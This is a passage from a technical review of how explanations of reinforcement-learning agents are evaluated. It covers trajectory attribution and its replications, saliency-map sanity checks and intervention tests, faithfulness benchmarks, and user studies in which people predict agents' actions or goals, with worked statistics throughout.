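Deshmukh and colleagues took the 70% to mean that people's understanding aligns well with the actual factors behind the agent's decisions. They took the other 30% to mean that people sometimes fail to identify those factors, and concluded that people need tools like theirs.

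On this reading, a score of 100% would have shown perfect alignment, and zero would have shown that people needed the tool even more. Neither would have counted against the method, because both interpretations depend on its answer being correct. The study can measure how often people agree with the method, but it cannot show who is wrong when they disagree.

Retraining could settle some of these disagreements. In the gridworld, researchers could retrain the agent without the trajectory that a participant chose, then separately without the one that the method displayed, and see which deletion changes the action. If neither does, they could delete small groups of similar trajectories. Researchers have already tested the effect of removing the whole cluster, but not of removing the individual trajectories shown to people. If deleting those trajectories had no effect while deleting the participants'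 choices did, the displayed explanation would be wrong, even if many people liked it.

Participants could also predict whether the agent would change its action after being retrained without a given set of runs. The correct answer would come from retraining the agent, not from the participants or the displayed explanation.

### A replication with nearly the same score

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study with 20 participants and two states. Participants chose one of the method's trajectories as the best explanation 72.5% of the time. When asked about all the relevant trajectories, they were 63% accurate.

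The first figure is very close to the original 70%, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues said in a presentation of the work that people had a good understanding. They still declined to confirm the original claim. This was reasonable, because the claim is about people being correct and they had reproduced only the level of agreement.

Agreement of 72.5% sounds high partly because guessing does well in this test. Two of the four options came from the method, so someone who picks at random will choose one of them half the time. Twenty people answering for two states gives 40 answers, of which 29 agreed with the method. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the probability of 29 or more would be

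$$\sum_{k=29}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.003$$

So people were almost certainly not guessing. The original study is less clear because the number of answers is uncertain. If all ten participants answered in each of the three studies, 70% is 21 out of 30, and 21 or more would agree by chance about 2% of the time. If there were only ten answers in total, seven or more would agree by chance 17% of the time.

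The 63% is harder to interpret. If it is the share of trajectories that people correctly marked as relevant or irrelevant, guessing would score 50%, and so would marking all four as relevant.

These calculations also wrongly treat the answers as independent. Each person answered for both states and probably used the same rule for both. In the extreme case, where a person's answer for one state always determines their answer for the other, there are effectively only 20 observations. About 14 or 15 of them agree with the method, and guessing would do at least that well between 2% and 6% of the time.

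The small number of states matters more. Suppose that all 20 people use the same rule, such as choosing the run that passes closest to the cell, and that the rule is unrelated to what the agent learned from. If they have an even chance of choosing one of the method's trajectories in each state, there is a one in four chance that everyone will agree with the method in both. Recruiting a thousand more participants would not reduce that probability, but testing ten states instead of two would reduce it to about one in a thousand.

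The random option was also flawed because Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew it from the whole set of trajectories, so it could come from the cluster the method had selected. With ten clusters of equal size, that would happen about one time in ten. A participant who then picked the random trajectory would count as disagreeing with the method, despite choosing from the same cluster. This would make the measured agreement too low, whereas matching the displayed trajectories to the state would make it too high.

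### Do more complex environments make it harder?

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) also repeated the work in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* and were more positive about the method. They tested it in the gridworld, Seaquest and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. They also tried a different way of clustering the trajectories and ranked those within each cluster. They concluded that the method was effective, but their expanded human study suggested that people found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

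A decision in HalfCheetah consists of six numbers, the torques at the robot's joints. Few people have any expectation about whether the front thigh should receive -0.96. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute one such set of torques to runs in which the robot gets up from the floor, which is easier to understand. But someone who accepts this explanation is judging whether the robot looks as if it is getting up, and cannot tell whether those runs produced the torques.

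The clusters may also be less clear in Seaquest and HalfCheetah. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that the gridworld clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviours, but could not confirm this for the other two environments. They had the original code only for the gridworld and had to rebuild the rest, so they may not have reproduced the same clusters. But if a cluster has no common theme, a person will learn little from a few examples about why removing it mattered.

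This makes Feng and colleagues' result hard to use as evidence about faithfulness. People may have scored lower because the environment was complex, even if the explanations were correct, or because the explanations were poor. The method is also most useful in complex environments, since in a small gridworld a researcher can often work out the best action without it.

### Explaining segments of behaviour

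A whole run can contain many different behaviours, so attributing a decision to all of it reveals little about which part mattered. Deshmukh and colleagues had already cut their Seaquest recordings into pieces of 30 steps and their HalfCheetah recordings into pieces of 25. *TREX* also uses short segments, but for agents with several objectives, such as a robot that should run fast but use little energy. It groups overlapping segments of 20 steps and trains new policies, leaving out one group each time.

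It measures the effect on the returns as well as on the actions. Let $\Delta R^1$ and $\Delta R^2$ be the fractions of each objective's return that are lost when a cluster is missing, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights that the user gives the two objectives. The cluster's score is

$$\text{RAS} = \left| w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2 \right|$$

(The printed formula has $\Delta R^1$ in both places, which must be a mistake.) With equal weights, a cluster whose removal lowers the speed return by 20% but improves the energy return by 10% scores |0.1 + 0.05| = 0.15. If its removal lowers both returns by 20%, it scores zero, even though the agent has become worse at both objectives. The score therefore measures a segment's effect on the balance between objectives. A person who expects the most important behaviour to be the one whose removal most harms the robot's performance may disagree with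 a correct score.

The segments in *TREX* also come from recordings of an agent after training, not from the experiences it learned from. The researchers recorded 25 new runs for each set of weights, with a random action 5% of the time. They then trained a smaller policy to imitate the agent from these recordings, and removed clusters from the smaller policy's training data. The results directly describe the smaller policy, and they apply to the original agent only as far as the two learn and behave alike.

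The researchers tested this on three simulated robots, using the returns and their own descriptions of the influential segments. These results are evidence about which segments the smaller policy needs, but they cannot show whether people would recognise those segments.

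## Does the agent act differently when the highlighted feature is changed?

Researchers can find out what an agent depends on by changing the highlighted feature and seeing whether the agent acts differently. This deliberate change is called an intervention. Unlike gaze recordings, experts' marks and participants' choices, which all come from people, an intervention tests the agent itself.

### Turning a heat map into a testable claim

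Of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected from papers with saliency maps, only three came with further evidence. In one case, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and when they watched it play, it mostly died of suffocation. In the other two cases, researchers changed the game. They put an extra pellet beside the route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorised, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent still shot from the left end and failed to clear them.

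Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form that would make every claim testable in this way. The researcher names the salient feature, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should result. For example, "The agent is focusing on the tunnel" becomes a claim that the agent has learned to recognise a gap in the bricks and moves its paddle to hit the ball towards it.

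Saliency methods already change what the agent sees by blurring or covering part of the frame, but the game would never draw a frame like that. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and let the game draw the frame. They used ToyBox, a version of some Atari games in which researchers can set the score and the positions of objects. They warn against changing more than intended. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

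### A tunnel, a score and some enemies

In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and many people have concluded that agents learn to aim there. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the saliency to follow the tunnel. Instead, the saliency grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Shifting the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

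This counts against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. It does not show that the saliency map was wrong, because an agent that had learned to use tunnels on only one side should have different maps for the two sides. Atrey and colleagues also measured only saliency, so we don't know whether the agent aimed at the tunnel after they moved it.

Their second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character, which is odd, because a person would hardly use the score to decide where to go. Atrey and colleagues guessed that the agent used the score to tell where it was along a familiar route. To test this, they reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

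All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. So the agent did respond to the display, and a map that most people would find implausible was right about that. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, whichever intervention they used. For one kind of map, changes in saliency correlated with changes in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but in the table of results only one of the four is.)

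Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency is not enough to determine how the agent behaves. That seems right, because the map shows where the network is sensitive, and several different uses of the score would produce the same map. The score's steady saliency may still be accurate, since hiding the score could disturb the network just as much when the number is wrong.

The last claim Atrey and colleagues tested was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. They compared distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies and compared them again. They report no correlation in either case, but their figures for the blurring method show a weak one in ordinary play. All five enemies had correlations between -0.19 and -0.32, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from -0.13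 to 0.13. Someone watching the maps would have noticed a real pattern, but distance probably didn't cause it.

### Scrambling the network

A map can also look sensible because objects stand out on the screen, whatever the network has learned. Guo and colleagues' untrained agents already had maps that agreed slightly with human gaze. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map stays much the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. Researchers can randomise the layers cumulatively or one at a time.

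The corridor network from earlier computes $z = 10g - 5$, so its gradient is 10 for the goal and 0 for the lava. If randomizing the weights changes these gradients to -3 and 4, the gradient map changes completely and passes the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives an edge detector as an example of a coherent map unrelated to the decision. It would fail the test because it would outline the same objects for every network.

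*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed, yet the method was one of the best in Wäldchen and colleagues' Connect Four tests, where it is called GuidedBackprop. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests why the results might differ. It describes networks trained to identify one of the two objects in each image. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered to each network, and these maps looked different from a random network's. If an image has only one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps will look alike even if the method is sound.

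Passing the test is also weak evidence. A method could compute the corridor agent's gradients correctly but swap the labels, giving the lava a score of 10 and the goal a score of 0. It would be wrong about the trained agent but would still pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the test to agents that played Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They compared five methods on 1,000 states from each game, including SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method. The other three work like this:

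- Occlusion covers a patch with black and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers random parts of the frame many times and scores each pixel by the Q-values obtained while it was visible.
- LIME divides the frame into irregular regions, deletes different combinations, and fits a simple model to the results.

Most of the maps changed considerably when Huber and colleagues randomised the weights. The exception was Greydanus and colleagues' method, whose maps stayed similar after the output layer was randomised. Replacing the method's blur with black made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps sensitive to the randomisation.

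A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the last hidden layer when someone blurs a patch, and $W$ the weights of the output layer. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta \rVert^2$. If $W$ consists of independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta \rVert^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, \sigma^2 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

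On average, the random layer's map shows only how much the hidden layer changed in total. A trained layer may give a similar map, because summing over all the actions loses most of the information about which action gained. Huber and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their result also makes it more likely that the near-identical maps of Guo and colleagues' agents came partly from the blurring method.

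LIME's maps also looked suspiciously stable on a similarity measure that compares edges. Huber and colleagues reasonably discounted that result because LIME uses the same regions every time, so the edges match even if the scores inside the regions change.

### Removing pixels in order of importance

A map that changes with the weights can still rank the wrong pixels highest. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests of the ranking in *RISE*. In the deletion test, the researcher removes pixels from the image, highest-scoring first, and plots the model's confidence in its original answer. If the ranking is good, confidence falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, the researcher starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

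Suppose deletion sets the corridor agent's features to "false". If an explanation ranks the goal first, the probability of stepping right drops from 1 to 0 and stays there, so the area under the curve is 0.25. If it ranks the lava first, the probability stays at 1 for one step before it drops, and the area is 0.75. Insertion swaps the two areas, so both tests favour the correct explanation, which ranks the goal first.

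Deletion and insertion tests don't always agree on images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps tend to do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. It argues for deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. Its own method did best at deletion, but the argument is sound, though limited.

Huber and colleagues used only insertion because deletion is so similar to how their five methods make maps. They covered the frame with either black pixels or random noise, then restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They measured the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage (the Q-value minus the value of the state). The table shows which map did best in each version of the test.

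| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | RISE |
| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |
| Frostbite | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
| Space Invaders | LIME | SARFA | RISE | Random map |

In two cases, none of the five methods was clearly better than chance, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned the methods' settings on this same test, trying 4,918 combinations. A map of random numbers beat all five methods in those cases, though by margins too small to matter (0.40 against 0.38 in Frostbite).

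The choice of covering affected the scores more than it should. In Pac-Man, occlusion scored 3.08 on the Q-value test with black and 0.54 with noise, below the random map's 0.85. When Huber and colleagues made the occlusion maps with grey patches instead of black, using the same agent and frames, the score with noise rose to 2.98 and the score with black fell to about the level of a random map. The scores therefore depended largely on whether the maps were made with a covering similar to the test's.

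The difference between Q-values and advantages is easier to justify. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked the game's score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score helps predict the state's value, so it affects every action's Q-value, but it may have little to do with why one action is better than another. A person would probably find the SARFA maps more sensible, but the other maps may be just as accurate about the quantity they describe.

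### Seven methods in XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark with six environments: CartPole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird, Breakout, Pong and a commercial basketball game. It compares seven methods in the four environments where the agent observes a list of numbers. One, the paper's own TabularSHAP, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and then computes Shapley values for the trees, so its explanation could be right about the trees but wrong about the agent.

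They used two pairs of tests, repeated for every possible number of top features. In one pair, they set features to zero and counted how often the agent still chose the same action. This should happen rarely for important features and often for unimportant ones. In the other pair, they added a little random noise and measured how much the agent's output changed. It should change a lot for important features and little for unimportant ones. The table gives the methods' ranks in CartPole.

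| Method | Zero the important features | Zero the unimportant features | Add noise to the important features | Add noise to the unimportant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GradientSHAP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6= |
| SARFA | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6= |
| TabularLIME | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

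TabularSHAP came first in seven of the eight zeroing tests across the four environments, but in only one of the eight noise tests. Xiong and colleagues take the zeroing results as evidence that it selects important features better than other methods. They blame its middling noise results on the weak theory behind perturbations, although setting a feature to zero is also a perturbation.

The two pairs of tests also measure different things. In CartPole, zero is an ordinary reading that means the cart is central or the pole upright. Zeroing the angle therefore tests what the agent would do if the pole were upright, which may be a large change from its current state. Adding a little noise tests how the agent responds to small changes, which suits methods based on gradients. Similarly, gradients scored almost perfectly in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' study when the right answer was defined as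 the effect of a small step.

Some other results are hard to interpret. In Flappy Bird, for six of the seven methods, the agent kept its action more often when Xiong and colleagues zeroed the "important" features than when they zeroed the "unimportant" ones. They also ranked features by signed score and by absolute size, and kept whichever ranking gave the better result. SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' method produce only positive scores, which makes the two rankings identical, so Xiong and colleagues effectively had one attempt at a good result with these methods and two with the others.

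Xiong and colleagues also describe a case from *Naraka: Bladepoint*, a commercial fighting game. Its bots attacked twice before using a special move, whereas experts attack only once. A general analysis identified the top five factors behind the move, and these matched human intuition. Xiong and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was working normally overall. They then applied TabularSHAP to one particular delay, which it attributed to an input that marked the move as unavailable. This turned out to be a programming error. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert sequence.

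Changing the highlighted input changed the behaviour, which is good evidence for the explanation of the delay. The earlier agreement with intuition had not revealed the error.

### States that never occurred in training

Moving the lava to the agent's right while the goal stays there shows that the hand-written corridor policy ignores the lava, since the agent still steps right. But this arrangement never occurred in training, and a trained network may respond to it in ways that have little to do with its normal behaviour. Suppose a network computes

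$$z = 10g - 5 - 20(g - l)^2$$

where $l$ is 1 if the lava is to the left and 0 otherwise, and the agent steps right if $z$ is positive. In training, $g$ and $l$ are always equal, so the last term is zero and the agent acts exactly like the original. When someone moves the lava to the right, $z$ falls from 5 to -15 and the agent steps left. It seems to have noticed the lava and avoided it.

If the lava stays on the left and the goal is moved there too, beyond it, the agent steps left again, towards the lava. This shows that it wasn't avoiding the lava when it stepped left before. It steps left whenever the two features conflict, and training never corrected this because they never conflicted in training. The intervention correctly predicts what the agent will do in the new arrangement, which may be what a designer needs to know, but it is a poor guide to how the agent uses the lava in familiar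 arrangements.

Covering pixels makes this problem worse, since no game state looks like a frame full of noise. Changing the game's state instead reduces the problem but does not remove it. In Amidar, the score never counts down from 3,000 in normal play, so some of the lost reward may come from the unfamiliar display rather than from the agent's normal use of the score. Wäldchen and colleagues avoided this in Connect Four by hiding colours during training, but their agent played worse as a result.

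### Features that stand in for each other

Atari agents usually receive several recent frames at once, and these can substitute for each other like the two signals in the earlier example. If an agent goes right when either of two frames shows the goal, and both do, deleting one frame doesn't change its action, so each frame scores zero. A researcher might conclude that the agent doesn't use the goal, but deleting both frames would show that it does.

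Researchers can't test every combination of pixels. An 84 by 84 frame has almost 25 million pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough, because the agent may have more than two sources for the same information. Testing combinations of objects is more manageable, but then someone has to decide which objects belong together.

Changing one feature at a time can also overstate how much each one matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. A short credit history and heavy borrowing together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Correcting either the credit history or the borrowing removes the full 4, so changing one feature at a time assigns 4 to each. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so each gets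 2, and a lender that reports the two largest reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Both calculations are correct, but an applicant with a mistake in their borrowing record would learn of it only from the one-at-a-time scores.

### When tests rank the same explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues show that such disagreements can completely reverse a ranking. They describe a model that has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations of this output on three tests.

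| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Error in predicting the effect of removing one feature (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Output lost without the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The tests rank the explanations differently because they measure different relationships between the features and the output. This happens even without noise or sampling error, and even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output.

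Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores doesn't specify which property of the model it is meant to describe. They compare eight measures on this point, including insertion and the noise tests in *XRL-Bench*. Their argument covers models that make predictions, but it seems to apply equally to an agent's choice of action.

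The disagreement between Huber and colleagues' results with black and with noise might reflect a real difference in how the agents respond, or just a poor way of removing information. Shanklin and colleagues accept that either explanation could apply when the choice of replacement changes the result.

### Choosing a test

Anyone choosing a test should therefore start with the conclusion they want to draw.

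| Conclusion | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Changing this feature alone would change the action | Change it alone, in a state that the game can produce |
| These features are enough to produce the action | Hide everything else |
| The agent would not act this way without these features | Remove all of them together |
| The agent needs this feature to do well | Hide or change it and measure the return |

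In the example with two frames, someone who names only one frame passes the "enough" test perfectly but fails the removal test. Both results are correct, because that frame is enough to make the agent go right, but the agent would still go right without it.

Researchers disagree about whether to measure actions or rewards. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for rewards because agents learn to obtain them. In their example, a car can avoid a collision by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. A test that requires exactly the same action might count a feature as important when it affects only this small difference. But measuring only rewards can miss differences that matter, such as which way the sign-following car turns when both routes are equally short. Someone who wants to predict that car's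 route would need to measure its actions.

Researchers should choose their test before they see which method performs best, and include a random map for comparison. They should also remove features in more than one way, including at least one that the explanation method didn't use. Huber and colleagues' grey patches show how much a ranking can otherwise depend on the choice of colour.

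## Do explanations help people predict an agent's actions or identify its goal?

An intervention can show that an explanation of an agent is accurate, but not that people learn from it. Researchers can check whether people do by using a prediction test, in which they ask people a question with a definite answer, such as what the agent will do next. Someone who answers "left" is wrong if the agent goes right, however convincing they found the explanation.

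In 2025, Gyevnar and Towers outlined objective measures like this for studies of reinforcement learning. They call an explanation actionable if people can act on it or use it to answer a question. Few researchers test explanations on people at all. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed.

In most prediction tests, people predict the agent's next action. An explanation that only stated that action would get a perfect score without giving any reason for it. Agents also learn to maximize reward over a whole run, so people may predict a single step correctly without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

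### Which goal is this Ms. Pac-Man agent pursuing?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify the agent's goal instead. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue and harmless.
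- Survive: +0.5 for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: -0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers know which reward they used, so every question has a correct answer. They recruited 100 people online, and each answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. The table shows the results. An answer counts as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

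| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past episode | A video of the agent acting from a similar position during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
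| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The study had no group without explanations, but its design largely makes up for this. Towers and colleagues paired each of 20 game screens equally often with all four agents, so the screen gave no clue to the goal. People who ignored the explanations would therefore average 25%, the same as random guessing, however well they knew the game.

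People gave 400 answers for each type of explanation. If the answers were independent, guessing would usually produce a score between 21% and 29%, so people did not do clearly better than guessing with either the next-action sentences or the SARFA maps. People shown the next-action sentences would have scored perfectly if the test had asked them to predict the next action.

People did best with the videos, but the videos are also the closest to watching the agent play. A group that watched ordinary recordings of each agent might have done as well. Even with the videos, people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, they chose energy pills and ghosts in 46 answers and the correct goal in only 41. When its goal was to lose a life, they chose energy pills and ghosts in 28 of the 100 answers, presumably because an agent that runs at ghosts to die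 can look as if it is hunting them.

### Why 34.9% is less impressive than it looks

People who saw the agent's predicted rewards identified its goal more often than chance overall, but mainly because of one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time when the agent's goal was to lose a life, and their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. Towers and colleagues point out that only the agent trying to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

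A rough calculation shows how much of the result this could explain. Suppose a third of participants (34%) notice the sign and everyone else guesses. Those who notice it always recognise the "lose a life" agent and choose at random between the other three goals when the rewards are positive. Accuracy would then be

$$0.34 \times 1 + 0.66 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.505 \quad \text{(lose a life)}, \qquad 0.34 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.66 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.28 \quad \text{(each other goal)}$$

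The average over the four goals is 33.5%, close to the actual 34.9%. On this account, most participants learned nothing from the rewards, and the rest learned only whether the rewards were negative.

The charts probably contained more information than that. An agent that earns 0.5 for every step it stays alive should predict a steady stream of equal rewards, while one rewarded for eating dots should predict rewards at irregular intervals. If the predictions were accurate, someone who knew the reward rules could have told the two agents apart. People may therefore score low on a prediction test because they could not use an explanation, even if it was faithful.

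The next-action sentences also had one unusually high score, 46.5% for the agent whose goal was to survive. But people given these sentences chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 answers, so they would have been right about that agent 36% of the time if they had ignored the sentences and still chosen "survive" that often. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to think agents were trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. That can't fully explain their choices, since they chose "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts", a sensible goal, only 59 times.

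### Why did people misread the saliency maps?

With SARFA, which scores each part of the screen by its effect on the chosen action, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots (37 answers out of 100). Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features that people and networks treat as important for a goal. They argue that a saliency map can reveal the goal only if these features match. If they don't, people will consistently infer a different goal.

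This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The overall score was within the range expected from guessing, and some of the pattern in the wrong answers could be chance. Also, as with the score in Amidar, a map can't show how the agent uses a feature. Ghosts matter whether the agent is chasing them, avoiding them or trying to be caught by them, so even if the network relies on exactly the features a person considers important, that person could still be unable to tell which goal the agent has.

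SARFA's maps did help the chess players in Puri and colleagues' study, but those players already knew that the goal was to win.

### Confidence and accuracy

People who felt confident about their answers with SARFA were right about 24% of the time, slightly less often than someone guessing. They gave 188 confident answers, nearly half the total. With the next-action sentences, more than half the answers were confident, and 28% of those were right. Confidence was a better guide with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (The five "very unconfident" answers were mostly right, but five is too few to mean much.)

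Accuracy with the next-action sentences stayed at 29% or 30% as confidence rose from "unconfident" to "confident", then dropped to 21% for "very confident". These figures don't quite match the statement by Towers and colleagues that accuracy fell with each increase in confidence.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The videos averaged 3.56 and the next-action sentences 3.50, although people were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. The predicted rewards were rated lowest, at 3.01, but came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues found the same combination of poor performance and high confidence in two earlier studies with agents trained on different rewards, one by Septon and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues (2023).

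Towers and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and four questions per explanation is too few to measure any one person's accuracy well. The researchers tested comprehension at the start but did not check later whether people were still paying attention. People who took longer tended to do somewhat better (a correlation of 0.325), so careful readers might have scored higher. The agents also sometimes played badly for their own goals, and a faithful explanation of a bad move could easily point people towards the wrong goal.

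### Predicting the next action

In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024), participants predicted what an agent would do in a five-by-five gridworld. The agent's goal is to shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. It can move in four directions and chop down obstacles. A semifactual explanation describes a change that would have made no difference to the outcome, as in "even if your salary were twice as high, the bank would still have rejected your loan".

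Gajcin and colleagues wrote two algorithms for finding semifactuals, which are alternative states in which the agent would take the same action. One searches states that the agent could reach within three steps, and the other goes back three steps and tries different actions. Each of 90 participants studied nine examples with explanations from one of these algorithms or from an older method designed for other kinds of model. They then predicted the agent's actions in new states without explanations, so they could not read the answers from the explanations.

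People were right 77.58% of the time after seeing explanations from the forward search, 75.00% after the backward search and 68.62% after the older method. The differences were not statistically significant. Gajcin and colleagues suggest that semifactuals may help people understand agents, but their study cannot show this because everyone received explanations. A group that saw the same nine examples without explanations might also have scored 75%, since anyone who knows the rules will expect the agent to shoot when it is in line with the dragon and nothing is in the way.

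Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, did include a group without explanations. Their method trains an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. It learns alongside the agent, from the same experiences, using the rule

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $r^{c}$ is the reward from source $c$. Taking the absolute value makes $U_c$ large near the source, whether it is good or bad. With γ = 0.5, which Alabdulkarim and colleagues used, stepping into the corridor's lava would have an influence of 1, and stepping towards it from the middle cell would have 0.5. To explain a decision, the method compares the average influences along the agent's route and along the route the person expected. It might then state that going down would pass through areas influenced by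 dangerous blue obstacles, so going up "feels safer".

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested this on 81 people in MiniGrid, a simple gridworld. Participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants did not know which. After each person's first guess, the researchers chose the dangerous shapes to make that guess wrong, then kept the same shapes dangerous for two more rounds. After each prediction, participants saw the agent's actual route and, except in the control group, an explanation.

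| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heat map of state values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

People without explanations got both rounds right 55% of the time, just from seeing where the agent had gone, compared with 25% for random guessing. Experiential explanations raised accuracy by 31 percentage points over no explanations. Comparing them with chance would have overstated the improvement as 61 points. The 31-point improvement was statistically significant, but the lead over heat maps and Q-values was not, with only about 20 people in each group.

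The experiential explanations were also the only ones that named the dangerous shapes. This information about the task would help someone predict any agent that avoids danger. That is a particular concern here because the rule for $U_c$ makes it depend, with enough data, on how quickly an agent *could* reach the source of reward, not on what this agent's policy would do. In the corridor, $U_c$ would show the lava's influence just as strongly for the policy that ignores the lava, so the explanation would give the wrong reason for stepping right.

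Alabdulkarim and colleagues did compare the influence predictors with the agent. For each action, they subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones, and the action with the highest total matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. But the lava-ignoring policy would also pass such a test if it used only states from training. A better test would use two agents that were trained on the same rewards but behave differently in some states, and check whether the explanations help people tell which is which.

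In this study, people's opinions of the explanations were a better guide to their accuracy than in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Of those who described the explanations as useful, 89% got both predictions right. This may be because participants saw the correct answer after every prediction, so they knew how well they had done before they rated the explanations.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a reason to ask about more than an agent's next action. Thirty people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, predicted their actions and wrote explanations of their behaviour. Most of the 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers in order to attack. The paper's method explains actions in this way, and it did better than two other kinds of explanation in a further study with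 90 people.

### Finding out why an agent failed

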